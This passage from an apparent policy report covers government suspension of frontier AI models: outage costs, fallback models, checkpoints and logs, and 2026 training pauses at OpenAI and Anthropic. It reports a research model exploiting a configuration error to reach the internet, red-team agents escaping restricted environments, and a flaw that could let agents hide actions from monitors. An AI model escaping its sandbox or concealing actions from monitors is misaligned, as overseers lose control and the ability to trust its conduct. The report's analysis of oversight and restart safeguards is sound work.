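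Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Written reasons would have let Anthropic immediately test the government's claim against other models. Requiring them need not delay a suspension, since officials could act first and explain within a day or two. Secret evidence is harder to handle, but officials could show it to a few employees with security clearance and publish a summary. Even an accurate summary could hide a political motive, though a pretext is easier to expose when it is in writing.

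The last three safeguards would do little against a hacker, who would not have to publish reasons or start with a mild measure.

### What an outage costs

Nobody has published a reliable figure for what the loss of Fable 5 cost its users. The best-measured recent outage of widely used software came on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The insurance company Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights in five days and told investors that it had lost $380 million in revenue and spent $170 million on the recovery.

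CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the crashed computers by hand, and restoring about 99% of them took ten days. A suspension that officials correct within an hour can still cause a long outage if it leaves customers' systems needing repair.

Losing an AI model is usually less serious than losing the whole computer, but the loss may last longer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model saves a million people an hour of work each day, worth $50 per person. Losing it for the 12 working days between 12 June and 1 July would cost them $600 million. If an older model gave them four-fifths of the benefit, the loss would fall to $120 million. This calculation leaves out the time it takes to switch to the older model, and any uses where a failure injures somebody.

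Businesses discussed the same danger after Congress began to consider kill switches. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that companies' routine work "could be disrupted overnight", and that a switch without clear standards could do economic harm. Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, worries most about smaller companies, which are more likely to depend on a single model. Both men also see benefits. Barlet thinks that clear rules could make companies more willing to invest in AI, and Guccione that customers could verify safety controls instead of trusting a supplier's claims. (Their companies sell security products, so they may gain from either the fear or the rules.)

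Nikki Bhargava, a lawyer at Reed Smith, says in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that companies are already asking AI suppliers for contract terms that let them shut systems down. These terms let the customer decide when to stop a system, whereas the bill gives that decision to the government. Bhargava expects some opposition to the bill because shutdown controls are costly to build.

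Few companies seem ready to stop an AI agent, whoever makes the decision. ITPro cites a Kiteworks survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, in which 79% had no tested means of shutting down an active AI agent in real time, compared with the 60% Kiteworks had predicted.

### Falling back to an older model or another supplier

The simplest backup is the developer's previous model. Anthropic's customers could use Claude Opus 4.8 throughout the suspension, and when Fable 5's classifier blocks a request, Anthropic now automatically sends it to Opus 4.8. A company that wants to rely on this has to know which of its processes use the newer model and test them on the older one beforehand, because instructions that work well on one model may fail on another.

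If an order stops only one model, the developer can fall back to an older one by loading it onto the same machines. This isn't possible if the order stops the chips. A government that wants to avoid cutting off hospitals and other customers should suspend the model where it can, and stop the chips, through licences or power cuts, only if the developer won't cooperate.

Companies could also protect themselves by having a second supplier. Many already spread their work over several cloud providers, but Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, points out in InfoCom's *Οι ΗΠΑ άρουν τους περιορισμούς στα μοντέλα Fable 5 και Mythos 5* (2026) that this doesn't help when a government acts against the company that makes the model. The backup needs to be another developer's model, and even that may not be enough. According to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI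 models* (2026), the US government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners.

Rival suppliers might also run out of chips. Suppose the suspended developer served 40% of all demand, and its rivals serve the other 60% with their chips 80% busy. The rivals have enough capacity for 75% of total demand, so they could take on another 15%, which is less than half of the suspended developer's work. Without a plan for sharing that spare capacity, it would go to the customers who switched first, and an advertising agency might get access before a hospital.

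### Weights, checkpoints and logs

A developer needs only a finished model's weights and the software that serves them to restart it, but resuming a half-finished training run requires more saved data. Common training methods keep a more precise copy of each weight and two running averages of its recent adjustments, which are used to calculate the next ones. A full saved copy, or checkpoint, holds all of this along with a record of which data the program has already used.

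The weights of the trillion-weight model in the earlier examples take up 2 terabytes. The extra copy and the two averages add 12 bytes per weight, bringing the total to about 14 terabytes. Without them, the developer could still resume training from the weights, but training might be unstable for a while. An order to preserve only the "weights" could leave out most of what the developer needs for a clean restart.

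If the developer with 100,000 chips saves a checkpoint every hour, a sudden power cut destroys at most an hour's work, worth $200,000 at $2 per chip-hour. A long suspension costs far more, so officials can stop a run without warning and add little to the developer's loss.

Investigators also need logs of what the system did, as does a developer that wants to prove its innocence, but logs can be deleted quickly. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it can study jailbreaks. Under the FRONTIER Act, a hearing could take place 40 days after an order. If a developer deleted its records on day 30, the best evidence would be gone before the hearing. An order should therefore stop routine deletion as soon as it takes effect. It should also specify who may open the copies, because logs contain customers' private requests and stored weights can attract thieves.

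### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI paused some of its own work several times in 2026 and restarted it under conditions it set itself. After the Hugging Face attack, it stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It then reviewed each kind of job separately and let some resume. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. It tightened the requirements again.

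OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. During the pause, which covered its latest models intended for release, OpenAI strengthened and attacked its research environments and extended its monitoring. It held back its largest planned run for longer while it looked for evidence of good behaviour in smaller runs, and started that run on 28 August. OpenAI did not claim that any outsider had approved these restarts, but said it intended to involve external organisations as its approach developed.

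The new monitoring includes a small suspension rule. When the monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts several teams. If they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. A false alarm should cause little disruption because people check it quickly.

The next pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and, according to the Associated Press, said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between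 systems and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

Outsiders had little chance to object to the restart because OpenAI described it only on 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One flaw they found could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told both organisations it had repaired every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this. The public therefore has to rely on OpenAI's account of the repairs.

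OpenAI says the stricter security caused "great cost and delays". At $2 per chip-hour, the developer with 100,000 chips would lose $52.8 million if all of them stood idle for 11 days. A pause could cost less if the developer used the chips for other work, or more if a rival released a better model in the meantime.

Some costs continue after the restart. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the inference it covers. If all 100,000 chips were running monitored inference, the monitoring would cost about $960,000 a day and would match the cost of the 11-day stop after 55 days.

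### Anthropic's pause of higher-risk training

Anthropic at first saw no need to follow OpenAI. On 14 August it said it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments (simulated settings in which a model practises a kind of task) for several weeks.

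The two statements don't necessarily conflict. A company can stop the riskiest exercises and keep training the same model on others, which costs much less than stopping everything. But it has to classify the exercises correctly, because a model might still learn something dangerous from one that looks harmless. No regulator had ordered the pause, so Anthropic didn't need anyone's approval to resume.

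### Evidence for a restart

Before a restart, somebody should explain what went wrong and show that it no longer happens. OpenAI did this on a small scale with an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. When the model behaved in unwanted ways that existing tests had missed, OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and restored access under monitoring. The new tests could show that the known problem was gone but could not rule out others, so continued monitoring mattered as much as the repair.

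Deliberate attempts to break the repaired system can reveal more and give a rough idea of how many flaws are left. Suppose two teams search separately, one finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the flaws the first team found, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of 30. Together the teams have found 25, leaving about five. The true number is likely to be higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones. If the teams are copies of the same AI model, they may also miss the same flaws, in which case the overlap between their lists would be much weaker evidence of how many remain.

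A restart also needs an agreed standard, or the holder and the authority may argue indefinitely over whether the system is safe enough. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are drafting one for jailbreaks. It would score each technique on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. On Anthropic's account, the technique in the Amazon report would score low on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same. A government could use a shared score to judge whether a suspension is excessive and when it can end. But the companies drafting the standard include those whose models would be assessed under it, so a regulator would want to set the thresholds itself.

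The authority could restore access in stages, for example by letting a developer resume on 1,000 of its 100,000 chips while evaluators watch, then on 10,000, and then on all of them. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only at full scale, but a small restart would at least show whether the repairs and the monitors work.

Outside evaluators would have to check the repairs before the last step for their approval to count. If they needed ten days and all the chips stood idle, the wait would cost $48 million, so developers would press for a deadline. A developer could then use up the evaluators' time by handing over its records late. To prevent this, the law could start counting the days only when the evaluators had everything they had asked for. If the developer thought they were asking for too much, a judge could decide.
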